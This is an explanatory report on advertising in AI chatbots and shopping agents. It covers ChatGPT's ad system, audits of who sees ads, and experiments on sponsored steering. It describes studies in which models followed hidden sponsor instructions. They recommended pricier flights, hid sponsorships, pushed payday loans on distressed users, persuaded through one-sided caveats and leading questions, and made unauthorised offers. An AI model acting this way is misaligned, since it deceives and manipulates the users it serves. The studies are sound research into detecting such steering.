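An auction program separate from the language model picks the winning ad and sets its price. OpenAI calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but doesn't give the formula on its help page. If the rule resembles the one for Google's search ads, a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid, and the winning advertiser pays only the minimum needed to stay ahead. OpenAI recommends starting with maximum bids of $3–5 a click. Only ads compete in the auction, so an ad for a flight can win even if ChatGPT has just recommended a better flight without being paid to.

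The winning ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, a picture and a link. Another model writes a neutral introduction to it. A final check drops the ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

Ads and answers run on separate models and code, so an ad failure doesn't delay the answer. The separation also makes it harder to steer answers toward the highest bidder. If the description is accurate, the model writing the answer isn't given the name of the airline about to win the auction, so it cannot favour that airline because of its bid. To steer answers, OpenAI would have to connect the two systems or influence the answering model during training.

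### What advertisers learn

OpenAI gives advertisers total views, clicks, spending and purchases for their ads, but not users' conversations or personal details. To count purchases, advertisers use tracking code on their websites or send OpenAI their sales data, so OpenAI can learn what people bought as well as what they asked. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes these tools as a way to improve ad matching too.

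A click can still reveal something about a conversation. An airline could write an ad for parents of toddlers, add a hint about family travel and give the ad its own web link. Anyone who arrives through that link has probably been discussing a trip with a small child, and the airline learns their name when they book. The airline would learn little from most ads, because OpenAI has promised guardrails against narrow targeting and the hints only loosely determine where an ad appears.

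### Google matches ads to the answer as well

Google shows ads with AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results) and in AI Mode, where users can ask follow-up questions. It extended ads in AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations.

Google chooses these ads based on both the search and the answer it has generated. If someone asks how to fly with a toddler and the answer suggests taking a folding pushchair, Google can show an ad for pushchairs even though the person never mentioned one. It can also put the ad inside the answer, whereas ChatGPT's standard ads appear below the answer.

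The difference between the two companies may be smaller than it looks, because a conversation with ChatGPT presumably includes ChatGPT's earlier answers. So both companies have an interest in answers that mention things for sale, even if advertisers can't pay to change the answers.

How often the ads appear is less certain. SE Ranking, a marketing company, tried more than 50,000 commercial prompts in ChatGPT and found ads on 26% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. Its earlier figure for Google's AI Mode was 29%. Both figures cover only commercial prompts, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would see ads. Some of the ChatGPT ads had little to do with the conversation. This may be because too few advertisers are bidding, since OpenAI has made deals with two advertising companies to fill unused space, according to The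 Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

### What answer independence covers

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always labelled and visually separate. It says this will always remain true. Read literally, the promise rules out steering answers for advertisers by any route, including training, hidden instructions and the choice of documents.

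In May, Asad Awan, an OpenAI advertising executive, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). This is narrower than OpenAI's published statement, because a company could leave its model alone and still change the documents the model looks up. The published statement is therefore the better standard for judging OpenAI.

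Even the published version leaves several things unclear:

- Which topics an answer develops. Suppose OpenAI tests two answers to the wedding question and users find them equally helpful, but the one with a section on hotels brings in more ad revenue. If OpenAI picks that one, it can say that no advertiser influenced the answer and that nobody got a less helpful one. A critic could reply that advertising had decided what ChatGPT talked about.
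- Follow-up suggestions. ChatGPT often ends by offering to do something else, such as compare hotels. OpenAI doesn't say whether that offer counts as part of the answer. Perplexity sold this very position to sponsors, though it labelled the questions.
- Time spent. Longer conversations have room for more ads. OpenAI promised in January not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but that was a separate promise, and the February post that launched the ads doesn't repeat it. It does say that the January principles still guide the test.
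- Payments other than ads, such as a commission on something the user buys through ChatGPT.

OpenAI can also change the wording, or keep the wording and change the product around it.

One rule for advertisers could affect ChatGPT's answers without anyone buying influence. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) says that the web page an ad links to must not block OpenAI's crawlers, including the one used for ChatGPT's search feature. A shop that had blocked the search crawler from that page would have to unblock it before advertising, and ChatGPT might then cite the page in its answers. The effect is probably tiny, because most companies that buy ads want ChatGPT to find them anyway.

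### What changed between February and October

| 2026 | Change to ads in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| February | Ads start in the US, below answers. OpenAI matches them to the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads, and keeps them away from health, mental health and politics. Advertisers pay per view. |
| May | Advertisers can pay per click and buy ads themselves online. |
| August | OpenAI allows some health and finance ads. By the end of the month, most campaigns pay per click or aim for outcomes such as sales. Whether the system uses anything beyond the current conversation depends on the user's country and settings. |
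| September | OpenAI tests Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and that users reach by clicking an ad. |
| October | Ads reach 89 countries. OpenAI announces picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and opens ads with four to six pictures to more advertisers. |

OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and mid-August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). It now allows some health and finance ads but says it still keeps ads out of conversations where users are emotionally vulnerable, so someone who has just described their debts may not be shown an ad for a loan. Even so, health and finance are the markets where users find it hardest to judge what they have bought.

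In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Outcome-based bidding changes this by letting advertisers ask OpenAI to find people who are likely to buy. This means fewer wasted ads for a good product, but it also directs ads for a bad product to the people most easily persuaded.

These labelled ads can increase sales without changing the answer. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a measurement company found a statistically significant increase in sales for a wellness brand that advertised in ChatGPT. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, so this one is weak evidence about the average advertiser.

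The new picture ads appear during what Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, calls the processing time between prompts. OpenAI labels the ads and keeps them separate from the image ChatGPT is making. The ads give OpenAI a small reason not to shorten the wait, though slow service also drives people away.

Sponsored Agents go further by letting users converse with an advertiser's chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) describes them as sponsored by a business, and users shouldn't expect an airline's chatbot to recommend a competitor's flight. But a user who has just received independent advice from ChatGPT might not adjust their expectations after clicking through to a sponsored chatbot. OpenAI's promise of answer independence covers ChatGPT's answers, and it isn't clear that it extends to the sponsored chatbot's.

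OpenAI also wants its ads to become more "native", which in advertising usually means closer in form to the content around them. In an interview in AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026), an OpenAI executive wanted ads to be native "both from an experience perspective and from a ranking perspective". In August, OpenAI again mentioned "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. This could be as harmless as a better-designed box. However, Google's ads also started out in plainly separate blocks and lost their shading over the following decade, although Google never announced that it would sell organic results.

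OpenAI has also taken more control over the ads themselves. Since October, its software has been able to rewrite headlines, resize pictures, translate text and alter links to make ads more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

### An audit of who sees the ads

In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa report the first large outside study of these ads. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* (2026) reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, which is about one ad for every 35 conversations.

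The researchers found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. They also found that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, regardless of race. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), three of the researchers later discussed who sees the ads.

The paper reports the income effect as an odds ratio of 0.98 per $1,000. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so each extra $1,000 of income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. This effect compounds, so a $50,000 difference in income multiplies the odds by 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.36. If an account with an income of $30,000 saw ads in 40 of every 1,000 conversations, an account with $80,000 would see them in about 15. That estimate is sensitive to rounding in the reported ratio, since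 a true ratio of 0.975 would give 12 and one of 0.985 would give 19.

Because the researchers assigned the incomes themselves, the difference probably comes from what the accounts revealed about income or related traits, such as type of job. It could arise without anyone deciding to aim ads at poorer people. Companies selling cheap phone plans may have bid more for those conversations, or the system may have predicted that those users would click more often. Outside auditors can't see the bids or the predictions.

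Among real users the gap may well be wider, because richer people can more easily pay for a plan without ads. This complicates the argument that ads let the rich pay for everyone else's assistant. The audit counted ads, not ad revenue, so richer users could still be subsidizing everyone else, but poorer users may be giving more of their attention to ads.

### Whether the answers changed

Neither the audit nor OpenAI's updates compare ChatGPT's answers before and after ads arrived, so neither tests the central promise. Clear labels are good evidence that OpenAI isn't disguising ads as advice, but they don't show whether ads have changed the advice. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued before the ads started, users cannot audit that advice themselves.

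OpenAI relies instead on its measures of trust. In March it reported that ads had not affected them. In August it said more vaguely that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", which could be true even if they had fallen. The March report is some evidence against Perplexity's reason for dropping ads, the fear that visible ads would quickly put people off. But it came less than seven weeks after the ads began, and Google's long experiments found an effect that short-term measures would have missed: users who had learned to ignore ads kept ignoring them.

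Measuring trust also doesn't detect hidden steering, because a traveller who never learns of the $300 fare trusts the assistant as much as before.

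## Experiments on steering by chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders cannot see the instructions a company gives its assistant, so researchers have built sponsored assistants and written their own instructions for them. This lets them test whether a model will steer users when a company asks it to, and whether users notice.

### Whether models favour sponsors when asked

The largest test closely resembles the example of the two flights. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. A hidden instruction named three randomly chosen sponsoring airlines and suggested favouring them. One version read, "Company guidelines recommend that you favour flights from the following sponsoring airlines". The model was then given a request for a flight from New York to Mumbai and two options with similar schedules, the sponsor's at $1,200–1,500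 and the other at $500–699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Claude never recommended the sponsor's flight when it reasoned before answering, so its 28% average implies that it did so in slightly over half of the trials where it answered directly.

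The instruction was mild enough that a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying, so these rates reflect how each model handles the conflict when a company gives it discretion. Every condition had a sponsor, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have picked the expensive flight anyway. They probably would have done so rarely, since that flight cost about twice as much and was no better.

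#### Richer users got worse advice

Models recommended the sponsor's flight to well-off users in 64% of trials and to poorer users in 49%. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest gaps, at 65% and 8%. Those two figures come from the paper's appendix. Its introduction gives 74% and 27%, which don't fit the average and the gap reported elsewhere in the paper. Letting models reason first widened the difference, mainly because they recommended the sponsor's flight more often to well-off users.

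The two kinds of user differed in more than money. The well-off ones were surgeons and executives on their way to a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones worked in warehouses or fast food and had a family emergency. Models may have been responding to the emergency. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues also told models the user's wealth and the site's commission in numbers, and fitted this equation to their choices:

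log-odds of recommending the sponsor = *α* − *β* × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + *γ* × (commission in dollars)

Here *α* is the model's starting inclination, *β* is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the site's earnings. An extra $750 is one and a half times the wealth of someone with $500, but 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models responded more strongly and consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission.

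*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on twelve models and found the same thing very clearly in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Increasing the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%. Increasing the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share by at most five percentage points.

So a model told to favour a sponsor does not push users towards that sponsor more strongly when the sponsor pays more. An investigator would therefore learn more by studying the people who decide whether to write the instruction than by looking for motives in the model.

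#### Telling models to put the user first

Adding a sentence that tells the model to act only in the customer's interest reduced steering in many models, though a good deal often remained. It made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsor more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o responded more typically in *Just Ask for a Table*, where its rate of recommending the sponsor fell from 45% to 26%. A company that wants to prevent steering would therefore have to test its instruction on the particular model it uses.

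Users may be able to do better by changing their prompts. *Just Ask for a Table* added a sentence to the user's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% across ten models with downloadable weights, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. The table itself probably contributed little to the drop, since telling the model only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate to 2.4% in the first group. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20%.

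This works because the user has replaced the model's judgement with a rule. It is good advice for anyone booking a flight, as long as the model has access to the cheaper flight and price is what matters. Someone who wants to know which insurance policy suits them has no such rule to give, and a user who doesn't suspect steering won't add the sentence.

#### Unwanted alternatives and payday loans

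In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the assistant to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsor's flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The paper gives conflicting figures for Claude 4.5 Opus, with 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones in the text, but at least 56% and 69% in the table.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and most of the recent models gave the price. But when models mentioned the sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The figure was 37% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude had steered least in the first experiment, and it never described the sponsor's flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, so a model can be fairly loyal in what it recommends without disclosing who is paying. The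 instructions didn't mention disclosure, so a platform that wants it should ask the model for it or add the label itself.

The most worrying result concerns users in financial trouble. The assistant had instructions to promote two named payday lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Users then said, for example, that they were a few hundred dollars short of the rent or couldn't afford insulin for a brother. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the lenders in at most 1% of its answers. Every other model shown promoted them in more than 60%, although the condition about the user's benefit gave them a reason not to.

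*Just Ask for a Table* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of their trials. It counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including answers that warned against one. The researchers say such warnings inflated the count by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 answers, too few to rule out an error of 10%.

#### How far to trust the percentages

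A second model usually scores the answers in these experiments, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. *Just Ask for a Table* found a sponsored recommendation rate of 47%, 65% or 71% for the same answers from the ten downloadable models, depending on the judge. Its first measurement of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with the figure of about 96% expected from the original paper. The judge had read the model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and counted that as telling the user. The finding that many models steer on request has held up with different models and judges, but a difference of ten percentage points between two models may mean little.

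The behaviour persisted in some newer models. Two Qwen models released in early 2026 recommended the sponsor's flight in 81% and 73% of trials. There is less evidence on newer commercial models, and it comes from different tasks. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tested AI shopping agents, found that putting sponsored products near the top of the results reduced how often GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product from 100% to 63%.

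Assistants can also make poor recommendations for reasons other than steering. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), which is about models that follow a user's stated preference but miss the best option, found that 34% of the time Claude Opus 5 recommended a home that was worse than another on the list. An auditor who counted every bad recommendation as steering would therefore accuse some honest assistants.

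### Whether people notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that copied ChatGPT's interface and mentioned products in its answers. The system inferred the user's interests from the conversation, picked a product related to the current topic and prompted the model to mention it subtly. For about half an hour, 179 people used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw the same kind of ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

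Between 67% and 88% of participants who got ads noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". About half of those with the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. At most four clicked on it, and more tried to control the ads by asking the chatbot to stop.

Participants who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more helpful and credible than those who used it without ads. With about 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it is another reason to doubt that a platform's measures of user trust would reveal hidden advertising. Standard tests might not reveal it either. When Tang and colleagues added ads to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, its scores on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding changed by less than three points.

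People's opinions changed once they learned about the ads, and many called the practice manipulative or intrusive. A platform that advertised this way would therefore rely on users not finding out about the ads.

#### The book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose as well as what they thought. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, which they expected to receive afterwards. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

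Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The others were instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these had no label, one had a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and one hid what it was doing.

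| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. All five models were about equally persuasive, whereas the models in the flight experiment differed enormously. One likely reason is that Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their models to promote the books, while the flight assistants received only a suggestion. A model's character may protect users when the model is only given a hint, but not when it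 is told to promote something as harmless as a novel.

#### What the detection scores mean

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said no scored zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of these that were sponsored. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said yes, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. The score was low mainly because most participants noticed nothing.

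The search page and the neutral chatbot hardly influenced anyone, so there was little to notice, which makes their very low scores less alarming. The score of 35.1% for people who had been warned and could see the labels is harder to explain. Some of them may have thought the question was only about hidden bias, not open promotion.

Hiding the persuasion roughly halved both its effect and the share of users who noticed it. The persuasive chatbot raised sponsored choices 41 points above chance without concealment and 21 points with it. If users leave in proportion to how many notice, concealment would lower the share who leave, *d*, and the platform's gain, *g*, by about the same proportion in the earlier condition for honesty, *d* × *V* > *g*. A platform therefore has no clear reason to prefer the hidden version, which would also look much worse if a journalist found the instruction.

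#### What labels did

The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% in the unlabelled group and 55.5% in the group that saw labels and a warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that labels are useless, because the margins of error allow for anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

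Even a fall of 12 points would leave most of the persuasive effect. Edelman and Gilchrist found that a clearer label cut clicks on search ads by a quarter, but a search ad is a separate box that people can skip. A label on a book doesn't remove the chatbot's arguments for it or change what the chatbot says about the other books.

Studies of other kinds of persuasion disagree about whether warnings reduce a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), with 2,610 participants, found that a warning slightly reduced people's trust in a flattering chatbot but not its influence on them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people were less persuaded in a conversation about public policy if they learned beforehand that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them. Warnings may work better in politics because people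 guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of novel.

#### A book or a dollar

Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful, since a chatbot might talk someone into a book they will love. To test whether the chatbot had pushed people towards books they didn't want, Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1. If it had, more of them should have taken the money, but the share who kept the book, between 30% and 39%, did not differ significantly between the versions.

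This is the best evidence from these experiments that steering can be harmless, but the test could detect only small losses. In a pilot, nearly everyone gave up their book for $2, so hardly anyone valued it above that. Someone who valued their own choice at $1.80 and the sponsored book at $1.20 would keep either one, and the 60-cent loss would go unrecorded. The sponsored books also cost participants nothing extra, so the experiment could not have found a loss like the $120 in the flight example, where all the harm is in the price.

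Participants then learned which books had been sponsored and could change their minds. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had talked with any of the persuasive chatbots, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. In the chatbot groups, roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book gave it up after the disclosure.

#### How the chatbots persuaded

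The persuasive chatbots almost always praised sponsored books highly, and often explained why a book would suit the reader. They rarely invented facts. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and raised doubts and caveats about the others much more often.

That neglect of the alternatives seems to have mattered most. Caveats about unsponsored books were the strongest predictor that a person would choose a sponsored one, followed by perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books. This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have added more caveats when talking to people who were easy to sway. Still, it suggests that auditors who check only for false or exaggerated claims about the sponsored product would miss much of the influence. They should also compare how an assistant describes sponsored and unsponsored products.

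### Where readers prefer ads

A platform can also add an ad to a finished answer without changing the advice, but it must decide where to put the ad. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four positions for the same ad in each of 258 conversations: before the answer, early in it, late in it, and after it. People compared the versions in pairs and made 18,576 judgments, including how naturally the text read and which ad they would be more likely to click.

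The researchers used these comparisons to score how much readers liked each place. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 is average.

| Place | Unlabelled ad | Labelled ad |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Ignoring ties, the chance that readers prefer one ad position to another is the first position's score divided by the sum of both scores. For unlabelled ads, this gives a 73% chance that readers prefer an ad late in the answer to one before the answer (0.352 ÷ 0.484).

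Readers disliked seeing an ad before the answer, whether or not it was labelled. They preferred labelled ads after the answer, where they also said they would be most likely to click. A platform that labels its ads therefore loses little by putting them where users want them, as ChatGPT does with its standard ads. If an ad had no label, readers preferred it inside the answer, presumably because it read like part of the text. As in Tang and colleagues' study, people seem to like hidden ads well enough when they don't notice them, so a platform that followed its users' ratings could end up disguising its ads.

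Platforms cannot safely leave this question to AI judges. Ai and colleagues gave eight leading models the same comparisons, and even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the order of the two versions was switched. The models also favoured ads placed after the answer much more strongly than people did. These findings weaken results that rely on such judges, including the higher scores that PILA reported for answers with ads woven in.

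### Steering through the questions an assistant asks

An assistant can steer a user through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Suppose headphones A sound better, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. B's maker is a sponsor. The assistant asks, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about sound truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends B. Every statement in the conversation is true and the recommendation follows from the user's answer, but A would have suited the user better.

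Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether a chatbot can steer shoppers through the questions it asks. The shoppers were simulated, with preferences fixed in advance. GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate step that had no information about the sponsor made the recommendation. With neutral questions, the sponsor's product was recommended in 16 of 40 cases (40%). Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should remain helpful, changed nothing. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's raised the figure to 70%. This second instruction made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

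The cases were few and shared a simple structure, so the sizes of these effects mean little for real shops. It is still encouraging that the mild instruction failed, since GPT-6 Sol is newer than the models in the flight experiment. The more lasting lesson for auditors is that checking recommendations alone can miss bias. AI judges examined 20 of the steered conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, and only a separate check on the questions exposed the bias.

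### From the laboratory to real products

In the flight and book experiments, researchers told the models to favour or promote something. No one has shown that OpenAI, Google or any other large AI company has given its assistant such an instruction. The 61.2% figure is an estimate of what a company could do, not of the effect of ChatGPT's labelled ads. Those ads are closer to the versions of the book experiment that only changed the order of the list.

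Before ChatGPT had ads, it appears to have done little selling on its own. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 279 first replies to people who seemed to want buying advice, taken from conversations dating from 2023 to 2025. About 23% contained wording typical of a recommendation, and none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Among replies to a stricter sample of 56 explicit requests to buy something, 43% contained a recommendation and none contained such a phrase.

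These word counts don't measure sales, and the book experiment shows that a chatbot can be very persuasive without mentioning a cart. Tannenbaum also writes for a company that works in AI and shopping, and cites a company-affiliated study in which a specialised sales agent did better than a general model. The only obvious reason for someone with that interest to exaggerate how restrained ChatGPT is by default would be to sell a specialised agent instead.

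The experiments apply more directly to businesses that build their own assistants on these models. A travel site can take a minute to write the kind of instruction that Wu and colleagues used, without retraining the model, and it isn't bound by OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT. It can also try several models and keep the one that sells best. Results outside the laboratory could differ in either direction. Real sponsors would target people likely to want their products, which should make persuasion more effective but buyers less likely to regret their purchases. People spending their own money may be warier than people choosing a free book. Each participant had only one session, so nobody yet knows whether months of good advice would make users easier to steer, as the claim about reliance predicts, or better at noticing when the advice changes.

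Instructions to sell can also make an assistant less reliable. In a small pilot by Tannenbaum, a model told to act as a sales representative proposed a next step in all five shopping scenarios, while an ordinary assistant did so in two. The sales model did not pick the right product more often, and some of its replies made offers the seller had not authorised.

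## AI agents that shop and pay, 2025 to 2026

If an AI assistant only recommends a flight, the user still has to book it and might notice a cheaper fare while doing so. The user loses that chance when an AI agent makes the booking. Many AI agents ask for approval before they pay, but if the agent picks a $420 flight when a $300 one is available, the approval screen shows only the $420 flight.

The platform also earns money differently. Advertisers usually pay for a view or a click whether or not the user buys anything, but a platform earns a commission only when someone buys. A platform that depends on commissions therefore loses income when its assistant advises a user to wait for a sale or keep a product they already own.

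Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that AI agents could handle $190–385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10–20% of the total, according to Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*.

### How the products earn money

In September 2025 OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT, which let users buy some of the products it suggested without leaving the conversation. The merchant paid OpenAI a "small fee" on each completed purchase. According to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not disclose the size of the fee but refunded it if the buyer returned the product. The refund gave OpenAI a reason to avoid recommending products that people would return, but less reason to avoid overpriced ones, because few people return a working product when they find that another shop sold it for less.

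OpenAI said that the fee did not affect product results, which it called "organic and unsponsored". But once a user had chosen a product, ChatGPT ranked the merchants selling it. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's list of ranking factors: availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. Only merchants that had enabled Instant Checkout paid OpenAI the fee, so a paying merchant could rank above one that didn't pay. This factor has an innocent rationale, because people who want to buy in the chat need a merchant that allows it. The list doesn't include the factor's weight, so we can't tell whether it cost users money. It would be harmless if it only broke ties, but if it outweighed a $5 difference in price, users would have paid more for the convenience without knowing it.

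Charging every merchant the same percentage would not remove the conflict either. At 2%, the $300 flight would earn the platform $6 and the $420 flight $8.40. The commissions would cancel out, as they do in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, only if the prices were equal.

OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts that the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Subscription revenue doesn't depend on what a Dot buys, though it doesn't rule out payments from sponsors.

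Meta released its own AI agent, Muse, in the US the same month. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says they use it for shopping more than anything else. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) describes how money would pass between such agents and stores as still an open question that September. Even if it earned no commission, a company that sells targeted ads would find a record of what people buy valuable.

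Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, compares products, fills the cart and makes routine purchases. Amazon already takes a cut of sales in its store and sells ads there, so it can profit from the assistant's choices without charging a separate commission. Amazon's Buy for Me service places orders with outside merchants at the customer's request. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) note in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that Amazon now shows its customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 such merchants, and that Buy for Me can order tens of millions of them.

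### Amazon's fight to keep other AI agents out

Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's AI agent out of its store while sending its own agent to other shops. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It argued that Perplexity's Comet needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Perplexity replied that its AI agent did nothing that a person with a browser couldn't do, and that Amazon wanted to stifle competitors in AI. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Comet from customers' accounts. The judge found strong evidence that it had entered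 them without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the law punishes a person who does so without permission. The judges held that the customer accesses Amazon, using Comet's AI agent as a tool. They relied on a description of Comet in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

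The ruling is narrow and leaves Amazon free to restrict AI agents through its terms of service. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says Amazon might be able to sue the customer if the customer is the one accessing the site. The ruling also leaves open whose interests the agent serves, since a customer can be legally responsible for an agent whose maker takes money from sellers.

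Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the court's August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September. The case had already gone back to the district court, where Amazon filed a new complaint on 21 September. The new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's servers directly, the August ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

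#### Who is protecting the customer

Amazon began blocking Muse the day before it filed that complaint. It said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. It also objected that AI agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had already said that it keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them.

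Amazon's security concern is reasonable, since an AI agent that can log in to an account can also misuse it. The complaint about personalised pages is weaker, because those pages also carry Amazon's ads. People familiar with talks between the two companies told Herrera that Amazon was worried about lost advertising revenue, the quality of the results Muse would show, and its own relationship with customers. By late November the talks were mainly about search results and ads, and Amazon would not need to negotiate over ads if security were its only concern. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside AI agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

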